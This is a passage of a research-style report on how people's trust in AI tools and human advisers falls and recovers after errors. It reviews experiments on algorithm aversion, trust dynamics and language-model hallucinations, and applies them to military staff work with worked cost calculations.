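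Beliefs about learning may matter more. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. If a forecaster will learn from an error, the error is a poor guide to later performance, and forgiving it makes sense. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings only as exploratory data and did not test whether the beliefs affected participants' choices. The belief would be partly right about a language model. Correcting it in one conversation does not normally change the underlying model, so it can repeat the same false reference in a later conversation, while a lieutenant who has been corrected will probably remember.

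### When the human is somebody else

In Studies 1 to 3b, participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own. People tend to think well of their own judgement, so some participants may have been defending themselves rather than punishing the machine. Study 2 shows that self-confidence can matter. Participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easy target, chose the model less often than those under stricter payment rules. They were about as confident in the model but more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67).

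In Study 4, the researchers matched each of the 354 participants with one person from Study 1 and showed them exactly what that person had seen, including the same 15 students. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model or on that person, rather than on themselves. Once again, seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it. More participants bet on the model than in Study 1, which suggests that self-regard explains some of the aversion but not all of it.

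But this time confidence in the human also fell. Participants who saw only the model's results rated it 0.44 points lower than the control group did, and those who saw only the other person's results rated that person 0.32 points lower. The difference of 0.12 is small on a five-point scale, so much of the asymmetry in the earlier studies seems to come from people's leniency towards themselves. A captain deciding whether to write a paragraph alone or let the model draft it faces the same kind of choice as participants in Studies 1 to 3b. A commander deciding whether to give the paragraph to the model or to a lieutenant is closer to Study 4, and may be less inclined to excuse the lieutenant's errors than the captain would be to excuse their own.

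In *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017), people received forecasting advice from either a human or an automated adviser, so the comparison again did not involve their own judgment. They did not use human advice more in general, but after bad advice they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more. They forgave the machine less without disliking machines in general, and this is better evidence for the claim than most of the 2015 results. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, though they had no relationship with that person. If people are more lenient toward those they identify with, the effect could be stronger on a military staff, where senior officers were once junior officers themselves.

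### What people prefer before they see an error

Most people in the 2015 control groups chose the model, so they can hardly have disliked algorithms as such. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied this starting point directly. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

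Logg and colleagues found that people moved further toward advice attributed to an algorithm than toward advice attributed to other people, a preference they call algorithm appreciation. Everyone in an experiment received identical advice, and only the label differed. When people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, they moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 30% if it was labeled as coming from other people. The pattern was the same for forecasts of song rankings (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%). When the researchers asked 119 other researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, the average prediction was that people would prefer human advice.

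They then reused the airline task from the 2015 studies, without showing anyone a past result. When the alternative was another participant, 88% of people chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. So people trusted themselves more than a stranger, but trusted the algorithm more than either.

Logg and colleagues point out that these results are compatible with the 2015 ones. They criticize other researchers for citing the earlier paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, when it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that users often trust a machine more than a person at first, but lose that extra trust when they see the machine make mistakes. High early use of a new tool is therefore poor evidence that people will tolerate its errors.

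Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors. The public showed the usual preference, giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both, so their disregard for the algorithm does not by itself show a prejudice against machines. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

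Other research finds a mild dislike of machines on average. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from research on 76,142 consumers, reports an average effect of d = −0.21, meaning that responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable. It also concludes that the resistance depends on context, is changing rapidly and is often a product of how researchers study it. This average measures how much people like AI, not how much they change their minds after an error, so it neither supports nor weakens the case that people forgive machines less than they forgive people.

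According to *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025), people may judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's partly because using an algorithm is less conventional. If so, staff at a headquarters where models have drafted annexes for years should forgive the models' errors more readily than staff at one that started using them last month.

### How large and how obvious the error is

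Other researchers have also found the drop after visible errors. According to *Replication report resources*, Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b in 2021 and found an effect of similar size, in the only published replication of the paper. Researchers mainly disagree about what causes the drop and whether it is larger for machines than for people.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion: When Do People Abandon AI After Seeing It Err?* describes experiments that varied the size of the error. Participants learned about the previous error of an AI or of a human forecaster and then chose between the two. The aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's became larger, and participants did not abandon the AI when both had made the same error. They turned away from the AI when its error was larger than they expected from a human, but not simply because it did worse than they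 had expected of it.

This finding is strong evidence against the idea that people demand perfection from machines. Users who demanded perfection would stop relying on a machine after any error, and certainly after one that was worse than they expected. These participants instead behaved like an employer comparing two candidates, and the researchers call their reasoning quite rational.

But simple comparison cannot explain the 2015 results either. People in the model-and-human condition saw both records, and they still bet on themselves even though the model's was usually better. Some of the difference may come from how the information was presented. A stated error is easy to compare with another, while the 2015 participants had to form an impression from 10 or 15 separate results, in which a few bad misses could easily stand out. Staff officers also see errors one at a time. Few headquarters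 count the model's false references, and even fewer count those made by lieutenants.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have proposed another cause, which Chicago Booth describes as diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. This could favour humans if their forecasts are more erratic than a machine's. Suppose a steady forecaster always misses by 4, while an erratic one is exactly right half the time and misses by 8 the other half, so both miss by 4 on average. If annoyance grows with the square root of the miss, the average annoyance is 2 for the steady forecaster and about 1.4 for the erratic one, so the erratic one seems better.

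Algorithms tend to perform consistently, and people may see themselves as less consistent but occasionally brilliant. In Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, participants chose their own predictions more often as the task became more uncertain. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they cared more about the chance of a perfect prediction and thought their own was higher. This explains a preference for humans without unequal forgiveness, since human and algorithmic errors are judged by the same standard. But it fits the 2015 data poorly, because participants in those studies thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction.

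How obvious an error is may matter as much as its size. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These put people off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, both with a predictive model in an estimation task and with a language model in a reasoning task. Blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to the aversion in another of the experiments, a direct replication of an influential earlier study.

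In the estimation and reasoning tasks, participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. This comparison fits the definition of asymmetric forgiveness, since the mistake was the same and the human was not the participant, and it shows little asymmetry. Prahl and Van Swol's result, however, suggests that people do forgive machines less. The results may differ because the forecasting advice in their study may have been bad without being absurd, and people may be more forgiving of a colleague whose mistake is understandable. This is a guess that no experiment described here has tested.

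Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that increasing participants' expertise weakened the effect of blatant mistakes. So an experienced major who spots more errors than a new lieutenant won't necessarily give up the tool sooner.

### From a missed forecast to an invented citation

Almost all these experiments used numerical estimates. A forecast that puts a student at the 60th percentile when the truth is the 70th is close enough to be useful, but a reference to a paragraph that does not exist is no use, however plausible its number looks. The type of error also affects how often users see one. The 2015 model missed by 23 percentiles on average, so its viewers saw some error nearly every time. A language model may produce nineteen correct references in a row and then an invented one, and by then the user may have stopped checking.

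Years of using search software also give people some reason to expect a machine's citations to be perfect. A library catalogue can return an irrelevant book, but it rarely returns one that doesn't exist. A user who thinks of the language model as a catalogue will find an invented manual paragraph much more surprising than a forecast that is off by ten places. The evidence that people expect perfection from machines is weak for forecasts, but they could still expect it for citations.

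A large loss of trust after one error may even be justified. An officer might think there is a 90% chance that the model looks up its references, in which case 1% of them will be false, and a 10% chance that it composes them from patterns, in which case half will be false. The officer then expects about 6% of references to be false. Before the officer checks a reference, the probability that the model looked it up and got it wrong is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, and the probability that the model composed it and got it wrong is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If the reference turns out to be false, the chance that the model composes its references rises to 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85%, and the officer should expect about 43% of them to be false.

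The same officer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new lieutenant is careful and gets 2% of references wrong, and a 10% chance that the lieutenant is careless and gets 10% wrong. One false reference raises the lieutenant's expected error rate from about 3% to about 5%. The officer has applied the same rule to the model and the lieutenant but has lost far more trust in the model, because the officer knows roughly how bad a lieutenant can be and has much less idea about the software. These percentages are invented, but they show that forgiving machines less than people is not always a bias. The choices in the 2015 studies were mistakes because people gave up the better forecaster and lost money by it, not because their confidence fell by unequal amounts.

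An officer might forgive software more readily than a person for inventing doctrine, because the officer sees no intention to deceive. People do get references wrong, usually by misremembering a number or using an old edition, but a lieutenant who made up a paragraph and presented it as doctrine would look dishonest. Experiments with numerical forecasts cannot test this difference, because nobody suspects a person of lying when a forecast is ten percentiles off.

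Participants also had far fewer options than a staff officer has. They had to use all of the model's forecasts or none, and they could not check a forecast before relying on it. An officer can open the manual, correct the reference and keep the rest of the annex. Someone who would have abandoned the model in the laboratory may keep using it at work but check its citations from then on. In a study with only two options, that response would have to be recorded as a rejection.

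Müller-Trede and colleagues' reasoning task most closely resembles a military staff's situation, because it used a language model and errors that people could recognise as plainly wrong. A staff can recognise an invented paragraph as plainly wrong only after someone checks the manual, and may never notice that a travel time is wrong, even if that error does more harm. On this evidence, a staff would probably turn against the model mostly over the errors that are easiest to expose, and would judge a lieutenant who made the same errors almost as harshly.

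## How trust falls and recovers over repeated use

Most of the forgiveness experiments measured trust once, after people had seen a batch of errors, but an officer who uses a language model all week revises their trust in it many times. A correct summary on Monday raises it a little, and an invented phase line on Tuesday lowers it. The officer's trust on Friday depends on how heavily they weigh each experience and how many of the model's errors they discover.

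### A running count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust in a machine as a running count:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α stands for the user's good experience with the machine and β for the bad. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, amount to β. (Strictly, trust at any moment is a probability distribution, and the formula gives its mean.) The starting values describe what the user expects before seeing any output, and a larger sum means a firmer expectation. A user who starts at α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust of 0.80, and so does one who starts at α = 80 and β = 20. If a failure adds 1 to β, trust falls to 0.73 for the first user but only to 0.79 for the second.

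Suppose an officer starts at α = 8 and β = 2, then checks 20 outputs and finds 19 correct and one fabricated. The correct outputs raise α to 27. How much the fabrication adds to β depends on how heavily the officer weighs a failure compared with a success.

| Weight of a failure | Trust after the 20 outputs | Further correct outputs needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27/30 = 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 27/31 = 0.87 | 9 |
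| 5 | 27/34 = 0.79 | 36 |

If errors and correct outputs carry equal weight, trust rises from 0.80 to 0.90. If errors carry five times the weight, trust ends just below 0.80, even though the tool was right 95% of the time. The officer would then need to see 36 correct outputs in a row for trust to reach 0.90, and a tool with that accuracy has about a 16% chance of producing them.

If the tool's reliability stays at r, trust eventually settles at

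r × w<sub>s</sub> / (r × w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r) × w<sub>f</sub>)

where w<sub>s</sub> is the weight of a success and w<sub>f</sub> the weight of a failure. With equal weights this is simply r, so trust ends up matching the tool. With a fivefold weight, trust in a tool that is right 95% of the time settles at 0.79, however long the officer uses it. As an estimate of how often the tool is right, that is too low. An officer may have good reason to fear a false boundary more than they value a correct one, but that is a reason to check boundaries carefully, and it does not make errors any more frequent.

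### How heavily people weigh a failure

The fivefold weight is only an illustration. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how much each success and failure of an automated aid changes people's trust in it. They showed 75 adults (average age 23) 150 pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew that it was imperfect.

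| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust by about three times as much as a right one raised it. Participants did not necessarily give failures three times the weight, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. In the running count, an officer at α = 8 and β = 2 who weighs successes and failures equally gains 1.8 points from a success and loses 7.3 from a failure.

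The final level of trust is a better guide to how heavily a failure weighs. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If trust had settled by then, and if a rating of 57 means that the participant expected the aid to be right 57% of the time, the long-run formula implies that a failure weighed between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. If a failure weighs twice as much, the officer in the example needs 9 more correct outputs to reach 0.90, rather than 36.

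Trust also fell more when the error led to a worse result. When participants had picked the right picture at first, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they kept their own answer. Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias, meaning that people judge the same advice more harshly when things turn out badly. But participants chose whether to follow the advice, so the cases differ in more than their outcome. In the cases with the larger drop, participants had also abandoned a right answer because of the aid. Under either explanation, a section chief who catches an invented control measure in a draft should lose less trust than one who publishes it and hears about it from a battalion.

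Older research shows the same slow gains and sharp losses. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. Trust rose mildly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports an experiment on automated driving in which participants typically lost a great deal of trust once they saw that the automation was imperfect, then regained it gradually if it did not perform poorly again.

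### What the running count leaves out

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector helped them, and they reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. It used each person's first ten ratings and then one rating in every ten to correct its predictions. The model fit most participants well, but some people's trust fluctuated in ways that the detector's record did not explain, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout. Errors can't lower the trust of users like those four much further.

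The trust model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, that each output is either a success or a failure, and that the user immediately learns which. None of these assumptions holds in staff work. A draft annex can contain thirty correct statements and one misplaced boundary, and the model cannot score it. The model also doesn't distinguish a misspelt name from a pair of reversed phase lines, since each adds the same amount to β.

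If the officer in the example had missed the fabrication and counted it as a success, trust would have risen to 0.93, even though the tool's record was the same. An officer who stops using the tool after noticing a fabrication sees no later successes, so trust stays at the level it fell to.

### Early errors and late ones

The timing of an error matters more if officers stop using the tool when their trust falls too low. In the running count itself, the order of outputs doesn't change the final trust level. If an error counts five times as much as a correct output, the trust of an officer who sees the fabrication first drops from 0.80 to 0.53, then climbs to 0.79 over the next 19 correct outputs. The trust of an officer who sees it last climbs from 0.80 to 0.93, then drops to 0.79. But if both would stop using the tool once their trust fell below 0.60, the first officer would stop immediately,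 while the second would continue.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested the effect of when errors occur. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box meant to mark the face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. They believed an image-recognition system had drawn the boxes, but the researchers had placed them. In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were right. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread.

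Early errors made people slightly less willing to accept a wrong box when the face was hard to find. Their final boxes overlapped with the system's wrong ones by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. Ratings of the system's accuracy and trustworthiness were similar across all three groups, averaging between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

In the second experiment, another 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the system had been updated in between. It was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% of the time for everyone in the second. Its accuracy in the first session had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with it in the second, or how much they said they trusted it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update. If language model users do the same, they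 would not at first hold the old model's errors against a new model on GenAI.mil, even where it repeats them.

Other researchers have found stronger effects from first impressions. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and others in which people who met errors early underestimated a system, while people who met successes early relied on it too much. Those participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system's output, which may explain the difference. The face experiments also could not show whether early errors make people stop using the system, because participants did not have that option. They are good evidence that early errors have little lasting effect on people who keep using a system, at least in a simple visual task where most errors are easy to see.

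### Errors made with confidence

Users seem to react much more strongly to a wrong answer that the machine presented as certain than to other failures, a difference the running count does not capture. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could neither know the answers nor look them up.

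Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. A control group saw the system behave this way throughout. For another group, the system answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal for the remaining 45. After those five errors, this group bet about 5 cents a question, while the control group bet 7. It also judged whether answers were right less accurately, at 78% compared with 89% in the control group.

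Bets hardly recovered after repeated confident errors. When Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of these errors, people who saw five bet an average of 5.3 cents over the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 cents among people who saw none. By then, they had seen 25 normal questions since the last confident error. A single confident error had no clear effect. Three lowered the late bets to 5.9 cents, and seven or nine lowered them no further than five did.

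The control group also saw wrong answers, about 18 in 60 questions, but its bets rose from their starting level, so errors alone did not reduce trust. Wrong answers given with low confidence confirmed that the stated percentage was useful, while confident errors showed that it could mislead. Right answers given with very low confidence also reduced trust, but less. Later earnings averaged 5.2 cents a question in the control group, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the confident errors.

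This result comes from a 2023 simulation and may not carry over directly to a chatbot. Participants bet on their own reading of the system, so a low bet may reflect doubt about the percentage it showed more than doubt about its answers. Ordinary chatbots show no percentage, but their assured tone makes most of their fabrications resemble the errors that did the most harm in the game. But participants learned the correct answer after every question, which staff officers usually do not.

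### What language model users report

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online about their everyday experience with language models between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey had 4 multiple-choice and 11 open questions and used ChatGPT as the example. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and sorted the written answers into categories. Nearly all participants lived in Germany or Switzerland, and 79% used language models at least once a week.

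Among the 187 survey participants who had used a language model, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. The 49% probably includes people who had never noticed a hallucination, because only 68% of the users said they had come across one, while 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Some of the large drops are also doubtful, because they seem to have happened during the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

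Few people described giving up the tool. Two said they had cut back to using it only in a supporting role. Others had returned to ordinary web searches for information, and some used ChatGPT as much as before but more warily. Thirty-eight percent said they always verified the output, 51% did so depending on the situation, and 11% never did. A quarter said their checking depended on the possible consequences of a wrong answer. One participant trusted the information completely where a mistake would be harmless, but only "70-80%" where it had to be correct.

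Ryser and colleagues conclude that users had adjusted their trust to the task rather than losing trust in the model for all tasks. The written answers support the view that many people distinguish between tasks. They are weaker evidence that trust had become better calibrated, because the survey was conducted only once and did not measure how accurate the participants' outputs were. The survey also can't show whether the people who always checked had started doing so because of an error.

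### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, observed how reliance changed from one conversation to the next. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it was right in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

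In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, which was about a question they had felt unsure of, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never learned the right answers. This time 90%, 88% and 89% switched, so four wrong answers in a row made no difference to how many students followed the adviser's next answer.

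These students had little relevant knowledge, which might have made them easy to persuade. For Experiment 3, the researchers therefore chose a final question that each student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and the adviser had to talk them out of the correct answer. The table covers the 203 students who held conversations. It excludes those who saw only a one-line hint, which persuaded far fewer people.

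| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched, when students had learned the right answers | Switched, when they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, more students followed the adviser that had always been wrong, although that difference could be due to chance. Because the researchers assigned feedback at random, the result is strong evidence that people need to learn the right answers before an adviser's bad record changes what they do.

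Many of the students could evidently resist a bad argument on a subject they felt sure of. On the earlier questions in Experiment 2, which they had answered confidently, 83% of those who disagreed with the always-right adviser accepted its answer, compared with 53% of those who disagreed with the always-wrong one. But rejecting one answer did not make them more careful with the next. In the running count, a suspected error seems to add very little to β until somebody confirms it.

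Reliance on the language model also started high. In Experiment 4, which gave everyone feedback, the adviser was either a language model or another participant. In the first conversation, 83% of people who disagreed with the language model gave way to it, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. By the fifth, if the adviser had always been right, 90% gave way to the language model and 51% to the human. If it had been right half the time, 55% gave way to the language model and 45% to the human. A mixed record therefore reduced reliance on the language model much more than reliance on the human. The errors mainly removed the language model's initial lead, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence that people forgive language models less than humans. Jones and colleagues also suggest that human advisers gained little from being right because they often explained even correct answers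 badly.

The experiments exaggerate the danger in some ways. Ordinary tools are not wrong every time, and the models in these experiments were allowed to use false information to persuade people. The student participants were also told not to look anything up, whereas a staff officer can check the manual. Checking gives the officer the feedback that the students lacked, but an officer may never discover that a summary left out a task. Users' trust should therefore match the tool's actual accuracy more closely for doctrine references than for summaries, provided that somebody looks the references up.

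### What people say and what they do

Participants' ratings did not always match their behaviour in these experiments. The students in Experiment 2 rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale of 1 to 7. They gave an average of 3.0 to the adviser that had always been right and 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong, yet they followed both equally. Anyone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the students had become warier. In the face experiments, early errors slightly changed what people did but not what they said about the system.

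Users' reports of how often they check outputs are also hard to interpret. In the German-language survey, 89% of users said they checked outputs at least sometimes. Ryser and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content. The surveys asked different people different questions, so both figures could be right. But some participants contradicted themselves, saying that they always verified the output and also that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically.

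*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) proposes a way to separate these responses. It distinguishes reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and from verification (checking it against another source). It also separates trying to verify an answer from succeeding. The paper is a literature review with no experiment of its own, and it covers systems that an organisation provides to its customers, patients or employees, a description that also fits GenAI.mil.

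All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Most used search tasks, quizzes or simulated advice. Direct studies of organisations' own advisers in real use are rare. When reliance drops in such a study, it is often unclear whether people doubted the answer, found the error or disliked the tool. In another experiment the review describes, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

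A 2026 study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to direct observation of any study in the review. They planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers and recorded what 77 people did while solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people who relied on the model too much often pasted in whole paragraphs, skipped understanding the task first and kept returning to the model. They also accepted misinformation after hesitating over it, so some of them may have doubted an answer without checking it. But the study compares people who relied on the model more with people who relied on it less, so it does not show whether a person who caught one planted error checked the next answer more carefully.

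## When giving up the tool is a mistake and when it is not

Some participants in the German-language survey had gone back to ordinary web searches because ChatGPT sometimes makes things up. Whether that was a mistake depends on what they had used it for, how long its answers took to check and how well they managed without it. How often a tool is wrong does not by itself determine whether it saves time.

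Blanket dismissal is disuse of the whole tool after one or a few errors. For example, a planner might get one false paragraph reference and never open the model again, even to correct grammar. Giving up a tool counts as disuse, and so can be blanket dismissal, only if some of the lost help was worth having.

The argument that blanket dismissal is costly has four premises:

- The tool does some tasks better or faster than the user would alone, even after the user has checked and corrected its output.
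- The error that put the user off is weak evidence about how well the tool does those tasks.
- The user can tell those tasks from the ones where the tool fails, without spending more time on this than the tool saves.
- The user stays away long enough for the losses to add up.

The staff at Fort Polk found AI faster than reading the division's order by hand, but a tool has to be compared with manual work separately for each task. It is reasonable to treat a language model's error on one task as weak evidence about its performance on a very different one. A false reference shows little about the model's grammar, but more about its reliability on other facts that follow no pattern, such as a unit's strength. It is hard to tell which tasks the model does well, because users notice some kinds of error far more often than others. The losses from mistakenly giving up a tool can easily last, since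 someone who has stopped using it sees none of its later successes.

### The camouflaged-soldier experiments

Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University and several colleagues, one of them from the Army Research Laboratory, studied whether people would reject an aid that performed better than they did. The participants were students, although the task had a military theme. They viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, for three quarters of a second each (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). About half the slides showed one soldier in some degree of camouflage.

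After each slide, the students said whether they thought a soldier was there and how confident they were. They then saw the verdict of a "contrast detector", which they were told scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a person. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and each student chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's.

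Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own decisions over the detector's. In a similar experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, 67% did so after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. The stakes were low, since a student who was wrong on 20% of slides when the aid was wrong on 10% would lose 50 cents on average by making this choice.

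The 81% is strong evidence of disuse but weaker evidence that the aid's errors caused it, because some of these students might have chosen to rely on themselves before seeing any errors. Distrust was also not the only reason they gave. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants explained their choice by writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared automated aids with human ones in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they favoured the automated aid, but in practice they were more likely to underuse it than a human aid.

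The evidence about errors comes from three further studies with the same kind of slides, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003). Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance.

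An explanation probably helps because an unexplained error could have almost any cause, including a broken aid. A student who knows that the detector responds to contrast can suppose that a tree stump or a shadow caused the error, and that the detector works elsewhere. But the explanation also raised students' trust where the aid did not deserve it. It did not make them better at judging the aid, so a headquarters that explained hallucinations to its officers could turn disuse into misuse. An explanation that identified the doubtful outputs, such as references and unit names, might avoid this, but the studies did not test that.

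### When the machine answers first

The timing of the detector's verdict mattered a good deal in these experiments. In another of the group's studies, students saw the verdict before giving their own, and knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They made errors on 27% of the slides that the detector got wrong and on 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that these students over-relied on the detector more than they under-relied on it, whatever its accuracy. The evidence on timing is indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies. Some slides may also have been hard for both the detector and the students, which could explain part of the difference between the two error rates.

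An officer using a language model faces both situations. Deciding whether to open the tool resembles the choice about the coupons, while reading a finished draft is more like seeing the detector's verdict first. The same officer could therefore be too reluctant to open the tool and still accept its drafts too readily.

Lower trust does not always lead people to give up a machine. In the simulated pasteurisation plant, trust dropped sharply after faults. Participants could switch each part of the plant between manual and automatic control at any time, but Dzindolet and colleagues note that participants rarely switched within a session, even after a fault. Some preferred manual control and others automatic, and they mostly kept to their preference.

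People can also lose part of a tool's benefit while still using it. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley studied aids that were right 93% of the time. Earlier research had found that people with such aids often perform worse than they would by combining the aid's judgement with their own in the statistically best way.

### What checking costs

The students with the coupons paid nothing to rely on the detector. A staff officer has to ask for a draft, check it and repair it, and these minutes can make giving up the tool a sensible decision. The saving on each piece of work is

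time saved = time by hand − (generation + checking + average repair)

Suppose that a paragraph of an order takes 30 minutes to write by hand. With a language model, it takes 2 minutes to generate and 10 to check. Most paragraphs need no repair and a few need a lot, for an average of 1.5 minutes. The total is 13.5 minutes, so the tool saves 16.5. A citation takes 5 minutes by hand and 7 with the tool, once generation, checking and repair are included, so the tool loses 2 minutes. (All these figures are invented.)

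The tool is worse than working by hand for citations because checking one means opening the manual and finding the right paragraph, which is most of the work of writing the citation. This would be true even if nearly all the tool's citations were correct, as long as the officer couldn't tell which were wrong. The tool is more useful for drafting paragraphs that describe a plan, because an officer who knows the plan can read a description of it much faster than they can write one.

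Checking also misses some errors. If 10% of generated paragraphs contain an error and the check misses 5% of those, one paragraph in 200 goes out with an error. The average saving of 16.5 minutes per paragraph is then lost if a missed error does harm equivalent to more than 3,300 minutes (16.5 × 200), or 55 hours, of work. A misspelt name does far less harm than that, but a wrong boundary that leads two units to fire on each other does far more, and that harm is hard to express in minutes.

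The next table gives the average time per paragraph in minutes, including the expected time lost to missed errors. We assume for now that people writing by hand make no errors.

| Cost of one missed error | By hand | Generated, not checked | Generated and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 8 | 13.8 |
| 10 hours | 30 | 62 | 16.5 |
| 100 hours | 30 | 602 | 43.5 |

Checking the tool's text is worth the time if a missed error would waste more than about two hours. If it would waste less, as with a note that only the officer will read, using the text as it is would be quicker. If it would waste more than 55 hours, the officer should write the text without the tool.

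But officers make errors too, especially at the end of a long planning cycle. If one in 400 paragraphs written without the tool also goes out with an error, the tool adds only one error per 400 paragraphs, and the limit doubles to 6,600 minutes. If both methods let through equally many errors, there is no limit, because a serious error is just as likely either way. If paragraphs written without the tool let through more errors, the case for the tool grows stronger as errors become more serious. An officer who rejects the tool because "the stakes are too high" is assuming that the staff's own drafts are safer, but few headquarters have counted the errors in those drafts.

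### Good reasons to give up the whole tool

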